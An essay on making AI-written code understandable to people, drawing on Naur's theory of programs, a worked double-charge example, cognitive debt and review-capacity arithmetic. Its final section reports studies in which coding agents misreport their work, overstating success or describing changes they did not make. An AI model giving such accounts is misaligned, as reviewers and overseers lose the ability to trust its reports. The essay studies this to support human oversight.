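# Making AI-generated code legible at scale: explaining its parts and understanding the whole system

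## What it means to understand a program, in part and as a whole

AI-generated code is code that a machine-learning model has written, usually in response to a request in ordinary language. Some software systems now consist largely of such code, and the models that write it can also comment, test and explain almost any piece of it. The people responsible for a system may still not understand it as a whole, because much of what a sizable program does depends on how its pieces interact, and an explanation of one piece may leave that out.

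Code is legible when a responsible person can understand it well enough for a task in the time available. Legibility therefore depends on the task, because correcting a spelling mistake on a shop's website requires far less understanding than changing how the shop takes payments.

### Codebases, changes and reviews

A codebase is the full text of a system's programs and the files that configure them. A component is a part of the codebase with its own job, whether it is a ten-line function that calculates a tax or a fifty-thousand-line service that takes payments. A specification describes what a component or system must do and is separate from the code that does it. Some requirements are invariants, which are conditions that must always hold while the system runs, for example that no two passengers hold the same seat.

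A test is a program that runs other code and compares the result with an expected result written into the test. Many tests run one component at a time, with simple stand-ins for everything around it, because such tests are fast and a failure is easy to trace to that component. A passing test is therefore evidence about how the code behaves in the cases its author thought of and the surroundings they set up.

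An agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code through tools, with little step-by-step human direction. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a cycle in which a language model issues an action, such as a command or a file edit, and reads the output before choosing the next action. Agents and people can both submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a codebase that can be reviewed before anyone merges them. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed changes. When a model reads them, this is called AI review.

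Code review spreads knowledge as well as catching errors. In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) observes that reading a colleague's pull request makes reviewers understand the code, exposes hidden assumptions and leaves more people knowing what the codebase does. He also warns that AI-written code tends to look clean, and that reviewers have long treated clean-looking code as ready to merge.

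A local explanation is a text that describes what one component or change does, how it does it, and why its author wrote it that way. A person or a model can give that text to someone else. System-level understanding is the ability to say how the components work together, why the system is built as it is, and what a change in one place would do elsewhere. This ability shows only when someone has to use it, and a person can lack it even with a correct explanation of every component.

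### Naur's theory of the program

The classic account of that ability is *Programming as Theory Building*, by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985). Naur held that the main result of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity if they can carry it out well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

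According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things. She can relate the program to the world, both by naming the real-world matter that any part of the text serves and by showing where the program deals with any such matter. She can justify why each part is the way it is. And she can respond to a demand for change by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

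The last ability is the least obvious. Suppose a library that manages its loans with a program decides to lend laptops. Someone with the theory can tell whether the program should treat a laptop like an expensive book, like a study room that readers reserve by the hour, or as something its design doesn't provide for. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct behavior. Only someone with the theory can tell which of them extend the design and which are patches that slowly ruin it.

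Naur denied that documents can carry a theory because having a theory depends on seeing likenesses between situations. A student can write down Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, but to have Newton's theory, the student must also see that a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet are both cases of it, and must recognise further cases. Naur thought no list of criteria could capture such likenesses, just as none could capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. More rules would not help, because following a rule can itself take intelligence, and rules for following rules lead to an infinite regress.

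He supported the argument with a case from experience. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the full annotated text, many pages of design discussion, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed an extension that ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

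Naur's second case was a factory monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and full guidance, but still regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

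These cases show only that particular documents failed particular readers, but Naur went on to claim that no document could have succeeded. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a theory merely from documentation, though he allowed that a new team might attempt to revive a program in exceptional situations. This would be expensive, and the resulting theory might differ from the original. He advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer. By the same definitions, a system that agents wrote and no person ever studied has never been alive, even if it runs well.

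Agents have reopened the dispute over whether documents can hold a program's theory. Monperrus argues, against Naur, that an agent's theory of a program must be written down because the agent begins each session with no memory of the last. He would put it chiefly in the code, where people can inspect it and machines can run and check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also rejects Naur's conclusion, arguing that well-composed prose conveys a program's theory effectively. Agents do make working changes from text alone, which counts against the strongest reading of Naur. This does not yet answer his point about patches, since a change can work and still damage the design. Monperrus grants that a machine cannot execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice. These survive in comments, which running the program does not check. His reply to Naur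 is therefore stronger on what a program does than on why it does it. Naur's three abilities remain a usable standard for judging whether someone understands a program, whoever is right about documents.

### One intention in several places

In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) recorded in detail how readers go wrong when they lack the theory. They treated understanding a program as recovering the intentions behind it. They called an intention a goal, and a technique for achieving it a plan. Readers tend to recognise a plan easily when all its lines are close together. In a delocalized plan, the lines are scattered over distant parts of the program, and a reader who sees one of them usually guesses its purpose from the nearby code.

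Letovsky and Soloway videotaped six professional programmers, four experts and two juniors, who had 90 minutes to change a personnel database program so that a user could restore a deleted record. The program was small, with 15 routines and about 300 lines, and some participants said its documentation was better than average.

One participant used the existing deletion routine as his model. It included a line that added one to a counter, which the documentation correctly described as the number of changes to the database in the current session. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and copied the line. But the main routine, which he was not looking at, checked at the end of the session whether the counter was zero to decide whether the file needed saving. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his code should have lowered the counter. Instead, it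 would make the program save the file more often than necessary.

Another line in the deletion routine set a record number to zero. In the documentation, zero meant that no such record existed, and an experienced participant immediately concluded that the line marked the record as deleted. His reading was plausible, but the line was actually there to switch off a shortcut in the search routine, far away in the text.

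The mistakes led only to some needless saving and searching, and a study of six people and one tiny program cannot show how often such errors occur. The documentation correctly told each participant what a variable held, but not what other code used it for. Letovsky and Soloway therefore recommended that documentation give a variable's goal as well as its contents, and list all the places in the code that carry out each plan. They had not yet tested whether this helps. They were more hopeful about documentation than Naur, though someone has to see the whole plan before writing the list.

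### A worked example: the customer who pays twice

A delocalized plan can do more harm in a system that handles money. Consider an invented online shop with three components.

The payment handler sends the bank a request to charge the customer. Because networks can lose messages, the handler tries up to three times and waits up to 12 seconds for an answer each time, or up to 36 seconds in all. If no try succeeds, it sets the order aside for a clerk to check.

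The queue holds orders awaiting payment. It sends each order as a message to a worker, which is a running copy of the handler, and the worker confirms the message when it finishes. Workers sometimes crash, so if no confirmation arrives within 30 seconds, the queue sends the message to a second worker so that the order isn't lost.

The key generator guards against duplicate charges. Every request to the bank carries a key, and the bank treats all requests with the same key as a single request. The generator creates a new key each time a worker receives a message, and the worker uses that key for all its tries.

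Now suppose that the bank has a bad afternoon and needs 35 seconds to complete any charge.

| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The queue delivers the order to worker A, which creates key K1 and asks the bank for the charge. |
| 12 | A has no answer and asks again, with K1. |
| 24 | A still has no answer and asks a third time, with K1. |
| 30 | The queue has no confirmation from A and delivers the order to worker B, which creates key K2 and asks the bank for the charge. |
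| 35 | The bank completes the charge under K1 and answers A. A confirms the message. |
| 42 and 54 | B, still without an answer, repeats its request, with K2. |
| 65 | The bank completes the charge under K2 and answers B. |

The customer has paid twice for one order. Both workers report success, and no component has departed from its description.

The tests pass too. The handler's test uses a stand-in for the bank that fails to reply twice and replies the third time, and this results in one charge. In the queue's test, a worker is stopped halfway and a second worker receives the message after 30 seconds, but the test does not involve a bank. The key generator's test confirms that two deliveries never share a key, although this is part of the cause of the fault. A test of the whole system with a bank that takes longer than 30 seconds to reply would expose the fault, but someone would have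 to think of it first. Osmani makes the general point that nobody can write a test for behaviour they have not thought to specify.

The fault could easily have arrived in a harmless-looking pull request. Suppose the handler originally waited up to 8 seconds for each answer. Three tries took at most 24 seconds, so a healthy worker always finished within the queue's 30-second limit, and a slow bank could not trigger a second delivery. An agent then proposes raising the wait to 12 seconds, explaining that the bank is slow at the end of the month and that longer waits will spare the clerk needless checks. The explanation is true, and the reviewer sees one number change in one file.

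A person with the theory of this system, in Naur's sense, would have stopped the change. She could relate the program to the world, where one order means one payment. She could justify the key, which exists to make repeated requests harmless, and she would know that repeats come from both the handler's retries and the queue's second delivery. She could therefore judge that the change was unsafe, because three times 12 is more than 30. In Letovsky and Soloway's terms, the plan for charging each order at most once is spread across three components, and a reader of any one of them sees only a sensible precaution. The at-most-once condition is an invariant of the system, and no single component's specification contains it.

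Choosing a good repair requires the same knowledge. Raising the queue's limit to 60 seconds would prevent the double charge shown in the table, but not one that follows a worker crashing just after the bank has taken the money, because a second worker would still charge the customer again under a new key. Deriving the key from the order number prevents both, since every request for the same order then carries the same key. Information hiding, which confines each design decision to one component, makes many such changes safer, but here the conflict was between two time limits, each private to its own component.

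Machine-learning interpretability, the attempt to explain what trained models do, has a similar gap between part and whole. Its researchers distinguish local explanations, which cover one prediction or a few similar ones, from global explanations, which cover the behaviour of the whole model. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) outlines a progression from single cases through groups and modules to the whole, but adds that global methods commonly reach only the level of modules. Local methods cannot validate the full model, according to *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020). Global explanations describe average behaviour, as *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) explains, and an average could easily hide a double charge that occurs only when a bank needs more than 30 seconds. Source code is a much better starting point for readers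 than a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Monperrus explains that a programmer can find a given line, read it, change it without touching the rest, and look up who changed it before and when. Knowledge in weights is diffuse, its origin is lost in training, and a correction to one fact rarely reaches the facts that depend on it. But he also notes that a person who can read every line of a program cannot always follow its execution, which is the only place the double charge appears.

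### Cognitive debt

The people who run a system can gradually lose the theory of it, even while the code stays in good order. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) calls this loss cognitive debt and gives the example of a student team in Storey's entrepreneurship course. The team had been shipping features quickly, but by the seventh or eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stopped. The students blamed messy code. When Storey discussed the problem with them, she found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. They had not written the reasons down either.

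Her name for the problem extends the older metaphor of technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. Technical debt limits how a system can change. Cognitive debt builds up in people when a team's shared understanding erodes faster than the team renews it, and it limits how well they can reason about a change. Intent debt comes from missing or outdated documents, such as requirements and records of decisions, and makes it hard for both people and agents to tell what the system is for. The invented shop could have tidy code with little technical debt. It would still have cognitive debt if nobody there knew that the two time limits interact, and intent debt if no document included the rule that an order may lead to only one charge.

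Each kind of debt can make the others worse. People who do not understand a system make poor changes to it, poor code is harder to understand, and newcomers cannot form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded. Storey describes her own experience of intent debt in *Cognitive Tours* (2026), a paper on a tool for recording intent. In one evening of AI-assisted programming, she made more than 20 changes and recorded none of her decisions. The next day, an AI check found that one of them contradicted a design record still marked as accepted, so a colleague who joined then would have read the opposite of what the code did.

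The student team is a single case without measurements, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but others have described it too. The programmer Willison (2026) had agents write whole features without reviewing the code. He reports that this worked surprisingly well until he got lost in his own projects and could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and finds similar complaints in many of them, including that people blame technical debt for a lack of understanding. However, many of these accounts respond to Storey's original blog post, and the review does not estimate how many teams are affected.

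*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that an earlier study of essay writing with ChatGPT used "cognitive debt" to mean reduced mental engagement in individuals. Storey uses the term for a condition of a team over time, so experiments on how well individual programmers understand AI-written code are only indirect evidence about her claim.

Some of the engineers who answered Storey's post saw nothing new in cognitive debt. They considered it a failure of discipline that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good documentation should prevent. Storey agrees in principle but replies that AI has changed the incentives. New structure now takes little effort to produce, and even a disciplined team must hold back for its understanding to keep up. Other critics doubt that this understanding is needed, since managers have always had to trust people whose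 work they could not follow in detail. Storey leaves open how much debt a given organisation can accept.

Large systems have always depended on knowledge spread over many people, and nobody in this debate asks one person to understand everything. Storey requires only that a team share enough understanding to change the system safely and coordinate its work. Tavantzis and colleagues take a similar view in their working definition of cognitive debt, which is the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their present or future work requires. How much understanding is enough depends on how it is divided among the team. Three engineers at the invented shop might each know one component perfectly, but their team would still have cognitive debt if none of them knew that the handler's 36 seconds had to be below the queue's 30.

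## Comparing the volume of code with the human attention available

A team can understand only the code that some of its members have spent time on. Anyone responsible for an agent-written system can therefore start by calculating whether the team has enough hours to read it. This depends on how many lines change each month, how many lines a careful reader can read in an hour, and how many hours people actually spend reading each month.

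### From lines to hours

Most measurements of reading speed come from research on code inspection, a formal kind of review in which programmers read code to find defects before it goes into use. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programs were written under the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work and log their time and defects. The reading rate affected how many defects a review caught, even after the analysis allowed for differences in programmers' ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects in the code but still missed many.

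Other figures rest on weaker evidence. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports a study by a company that sells review tools. It advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, because reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200. The University of Washington's lecture slide *Inspection rate* gives a rate of 125 statements an hour for one person preparing for an inspection, but cites no study. It puts the total time for everyone involved, including meetings, at 40 person-hours for 500 statements, or about 40 person-years for a million lines.

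The volume of code can change much faster than any of these rates. *The big bang*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that a financial company went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, and built up a backlog of a million lines awaiting review. The figures come from the head of a security startup, who has a commercial interest in the problem, but they make a convenient example. The table assumes that each reviewer reads for 80 hours a month, about half a full-time job. Its two higher rates, 300 and 500 lines an hour, are illustrative and are faster than Kemerer and Paulk recommend.

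| Lines read in an hour | Hours for 25,000 lines | Hours for 250,000 lines | Reviewers for 250,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 200 | 2,000 | 25 |
| 200 | 125 | 1,250 | 16 |
| 300 | 83 | 833 | 10 |
| 500 | 50 | 500 | 6 |

At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer could almost keep up with the old volume of code, but keeping up with the new volume would take about ten. Those ten would need another four months to clear the backlog if no new code arrived.

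To do this count for a real system, a team should leave out copied libraries and files that tools generate automatically, time a few of its own reviews to find its reading rate, and use the hours people spent reading last month instead of planned hours. The number of lines the team can read is the number of readers times the hours each has times the lines read per hour. Three reviewers with 80 hours each, at 300 lines an hour, can read 72,000 lines, which covers all of the old volume in the example and 29% of the new.

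The result is probably optimistic. Research on reading rates has studied people looking for defects, and a reader who finds a defect may not be able to explain how the system fits together. Readers also differ in how much they accomplish in an hour. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2010) describe an experiment at the telecommunications company Lucent, where researchers followed 88 inspections of a 65,000-line compiler over 18 months. They varied the number of reviewers and the number of teams, but the reviewers' expertise explained the results better than either. Ten newly hired readers would therefore not supply the attention that the table shows is needed.

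### From lines to interactions

A line count also misses small changes that affect distant parts of the system, such as the single altered number that led to double charges in the invented shop. A reviewer can read such a change in a few seconds but must understand several components to judge it.

The number of possible pairs of components gives a rough idea of how quickly such work could grow. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 40 components to 400 increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 780 to 79,800.

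These numbers are upper bounds because most pairs of components in a sensibly built system do not interact. The shop's newsletter and its tax calculation, for example, might share no data, never call each other and compete for no resource. If each component relies on five others, 40 components have 200 direct dependencies and 400 have 2,000, so the number of dependencies grows in proportion to the number of components. A team can extract most direct dependencies from the code automatically, and counting them gives a better estimate of the work than counting pairs.

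The list can still be too short. The handler's 36 seconds conflicted with the queue's 30, although neither component referred to the other's time limit. Pairs also don't cover everything, since the double charge needed three components. A system of 400 components has more than ten million possible groups of three, which is too many for anyone to examine, so a team has to know which few matter. That knowledge is part of what Naur called the theory of the program.

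### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

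The study used a difference-in-differences design. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Simply comparing people who used AI with people who did not would have been misleading, because early adopters were already more productive. The subtraction also removes changes that affected everyone equally. For example, if the new target made everyone split their work into 10% more pull requests, that 10% would cancel out. The design assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

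The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with further use. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, adoption and accumulated use together raised output by 46%, and company-wide trends accounted for the rest of the increase. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The size of AI's contribution is therefore uncertain, but reviewers had more code to review whatever the cause.

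The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average developer went from 5,246 changed lines a month to 12,505. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need about 17 hours to read the earlier amount and 42 hours to read the later one. If every developer read as much as they wrote, reading would take about a quarter of their working month, which is a lot of time, but feasible. The company might have kept up with careful reading if it had given up part of its gain in speed.

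The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If there were 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review; in the later period there would be about 310, and about 99 would have none.

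The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number rose with the total. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but their approvals without comments roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully, but one with twice the load and no more time has less opportunity to do so.

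These review figures are counts over time, and the difference-in-differences design does not show that AI caused the changes in them. Attention fell across the company's code in general, and reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were no less likely to receive a human review. After the mandate, the labeled pull requests also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

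*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites usage data from more than 10,000 developers that suggests a similar imbalance, with 98% more merged pull requests and 91% more review time. Farrag takes these figures from other reports, and review time may include hours when a change is waiting for a reviewer, so they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

### What flat revert rates can show

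The strongest evidence against alarm comes from the same company. If the thinner reviews had let through many more bad changes, developers should have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. He and colleagues also found that authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days more often after merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes. However, they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

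He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, and it counts against the prediction that a company would quickly run into trouble if people read less of its code. But the measures have known weaknesses. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and the data cannot show whether they fixed old defects or new ones. Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses many incidents, and it misses code that works now but will be hard to change later.

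Revert rates are even weaker evidence about understanding, because developers revert a change after someone has noticed that it did harm. In the invented shop, the longer wait could go unnoticed for weeks until the bank had a slow afternoon, and even then someone would have to connect the complaints with the change. Cognitive debt may take longer to show, as it did in Storey's student team, because it causes problems when people have to extend a system or repair it in unfamiliar circumstances. We would expect a flat revert rate if the missing human reviews had been unnecessary, but also if the harm from skipping them had not yet appeared. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask the developers to explain or extend the code that nobody had reviewed.

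### How much code AI writes elsewhere

By the end of He and colleagues' study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects comparable figures that large AI developers have given for themselves. Anthropic stated that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% in an interview. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

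All three percentages are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools, and they may not count the same thing. A company can count merged lines or newly written ones, and can credit an AI-written line that a person edited to either the AI or the person. The percentages also don't measure how much of the code anyone read. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He was describing only his own habits, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier laboratory has published a measure of how well its staff understand the code that agents write.

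The study therefore examined 2,135 open-source repositories (separately stored codebases) from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter of that period, about 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI tools, such as an automatic signature. The true share is probably higher, because many uses of AI leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code as in early 2024.

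Most of this code still had a human reviewer. The share of pull requests with at least one human review stayed near 80% where no AI use was detected. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower where AI use was detected, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests. Human review fell most clearly among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, which they call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024, but only about 20% in June 2026. In repositories active throughout the study, the rate was about 44% that month, so much of the fall came from projects that joined the data later. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and did not establish whether the accounts used AI.

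Comments fell more sharply. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about 4 comments for every 1,000 lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 where no AI use was detected and 1.4 where it was. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention.

Part of the decline, however, is due to larger pull requests. The totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600. Comments per pull request fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1, while comments per line fell by more than half. The line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers may sensibly skip. A reviewer may also write less because an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious points, or may read a change closely and find nothing to say. The data are consistent with the view that human attention has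 not grown as fast as the code, but they do not measure how much anyone understood. Bodkin and colleagues propose using such figures only to choose which work to examine more closely in what they call comprehension audits.

### Did anyone ever read the whole system?

Experienced programmers can reply to these numbers that nobody ever read every line of a large human-written system either, and such systems have run banks and telephone networks for decades.

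Almost every large system would have failed a standard of complete reading long before coding agents arrived. Companies rarely inspected all their code, because inspecting a million lines would take 40 person-years by the University of Washington's estimate. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes how hard industry found it to adopt inspections, and notes that tight schedules made reviews easy to ignore. Many organisations also depend on old code whose authors have left.

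But the reply is about what one person has read, and a team can divide the work. In a human-written system, someone wrote each line and usually had a reason for it at the time. Often a second person read it too, and most large, successful open-source projects used such peer review as one of their main quality controls. The team could therefore know the whole system between them, even though no individual did. When an agent writes a change and another model approves it, there may be parts of the system that no person has ever known.

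Reviewers used to keep up easily because people wrote code slowly. According to DT Next, engineers might have written only a few dozen lines of carefully checked code a day. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague could read 50 lines in ten minutes. Engineers also learned the system as they built it.

The computer scientist Meir Lehman described a related limit, which he called the law of conservation of familiarity. It is one of several laws he proposed after studying how large programs, beginning with IBM's operating system OS/360, grew from one release to the next. Everyone who works on a program in use has to stay familiar with what it contains and how it behaves. If a release adds too much new material to learn, people lose their familiarity with the program, the next changes go badly, and they have to slow down to fix the problems. Lehman concluded that the average growth per release should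 stay roughly constant over a system's life.

This empirical generalisation has exceptions. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, grew at an increasing rate for years without collapsing. Much of the growth was in drivers, the code that connects the kernel to particular devices, and programmers can largely understand each driver separately. Linux is therefore evidence against constant growth as a general rule, but much weaker evidence against Lehman's explanation, because a new driver adds little to what most other contributors must know.

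The company studied by He and colleagues offers a weak test. Its code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and no crisis appeared in the available measures. But adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, while the increase in older ones was only 12% and not statistically significant. This difference would be expected if how well people know old code limits how fast they can safely change it. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason.

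Agents remove the limit that human writing speed placed on how fast code is produced, but if Lehman was right, people still need to be familiar with the system. Reading only part of it, as people did before, can still work if they choose that part deliberately. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human approval, and to keep track of the code that people no longer review.

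### Deciding what people must read

One way to choose is to rank components by how much harm an error could do, how easily someone could reverse it, and how many other components depend on each one. The table applies these criteria to a few components of the invented shop.

| Component | Worst plausible error | Can the shop reverse it? | Direct dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly clean-up job | Deletes current customer records | No, if the backups expire first | 0 |
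| Price library | Undercharges on every order | Rarely, since few customers would pay the difference | 9 |
| Order queue | Sends the same order twice | Partly, through refunds | 6 |
| Payment handler | Charges a customer twice | Partly, through refunds | 1 |
| Key generator | Lets a repeated request cause a second charge | Partly, through refunds | 1 |
| Product search | Hides some products | Yes, by restoring the old version | 2 |
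| Sales dashboard | Shows a wrong total | Yes, by correcting the query | 0 |

Harm and reversibility should come first. Multiplying the columns' scores would give the clean-up job a zero because it has no dependents, even though it could destroy the business in one night. Reversibility should include the time it takes to notice an error, because a backup kept for 30 days cannot restore data if someone discovers the deletion after 40.

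Reviewers can rank components with similar estimated harm by their number of dependents. A component with many dependents may also do more harm than estimated. A function that formats dates may look trivial even though payment deadlines depend on it, so the estimate for a component with many dependents needs rechecking even if the component's own errors seem mild.

Ranking components one at a time would still miss the double charge, because the key generator is short, has one dependent and does exactly what its specification requires. A team should therefore also list the system's most important invariants, such as the rule that an order leads to at most one charge. All the components that help maintain an invariant should get the rank of the most serious component among them, and the same people should read changes to all of them. In the shop, a new time limit in the queue would go to someone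 who also knows the payment handler, however small the change.

The team can then work down the list, allotting the reading hours it counted. If it can read 72,000 lines a month, and changes to the clean-up job, the price library and the payment components come to 50,000, it has 22,000 left for samples of everything else. If changes to the top group alone came to 150,000 lines, the team would have to find more qualified readers, slow the changes to those components, or make the changes smaller. Moving some of those components down the list to make the numbers fit would defeat the purpose of ranking them.

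The ranking depends on judgement, and a team that does not understand its system may get it wrong. The team can correct some mistakes by using past incidents and the automatically extracted list of dependencies. A component's rank can also change while its code stays the same. If the checkout page starts taking its prices from product search, an error in search can cause the shop to undercharge customers, so a person should read the next change to search.

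## Getting explanations of individual parts and checking that they are true

For code that people must read, a true explanation from the agent can save much of the reading time. A false one can be worse than none, because it leads reviewers to expect the code to do something it doesn't.

### What an agent can supply

An agent can write several kinds of text about a component or a change, and each answers a different question.

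| Text | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Comment | What is this line or variable for? |
| Summary | What does this component do? |
| Pull-request description | What does this change alter, and what is it for? |
| Work report, sent when the agent finishes a task | What did the agent do, and what did it check? |
| Stated reason | Why did the agent choose this design over another? |
| Test | What should the code return for this input? |

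An explanation can be readable, match what the code does, and give the real reason for the design, but none of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose the agent that raised the invented shop's wait to 12 seconds says it did so because the bank's manual recommends that figure. The explanation is easy to read, and the code does wait 12 seconds, but the agent may have chosen 12 because a test kept failing at 8. If so, a programmer who later sees that the manual now recommends 8 will lower the wait and bring the failure back.

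Models already write readably. In *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (2025), human raters compared short notes on the same code changes and scored the developers' own notes well below those written by models. But fluency is not evidence that an explanation is true. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), GPT-2, an early and very small language model, had to explain a standard sorting routine and produced grammatical text that described a different algorithm. GPT-2's failures don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

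### Whether descriptions match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) searched 23,247 pull requests by five agents for descriptions that did not fit the change. Each pull request got a score based on three signals: whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had actually changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, scored low enough to count as clear mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

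They also classified 432 descriptions that human annotators had judged partly or wholly wrong. Of these, 45% described changes the agent had not made, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholder or boilerplate text.

The figure of 1.7% is probably too low. In a sample of 600 that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false positives. The score also cannot detect false statements about what the code does. A description could score perfectly even if it said the code waits 12 seconds when it actually waits 120. Reviewers merged 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, so they may have noticed many of the bad descriptions, but some of the flagged pull requests may just have been unfinished.

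A commit is a saved code change with its own message, and a pull request can contain several commits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. But agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.88. Both measures compare the meaning of texts without checking whether they are true, so "waits 8 seconds" and "waits 12 seconds" would look very similar. The same caution applies to *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which found consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their changes.

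People who check each statement find many more errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled real conversations between developers and agents and compared the claims in 435 work reports with records of what the agents had done. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it. Of the reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. The paper's results for automatic detection imply that about one in five of the claims that could be settled were unfaithful.

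This 37% is compatible with Gong and colleagues' 1.7%. A work report makes many claims, including claims about what the agent tested, and a single unsupported claim was enough for the report to count toward the 37%. Some of the unsupported claims may also have been true.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent overstated its success, and in 12% it gave a faulty technical explanation. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every result. The agent described its edit correctly, but its conclusion about the whole system was false because the page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default.

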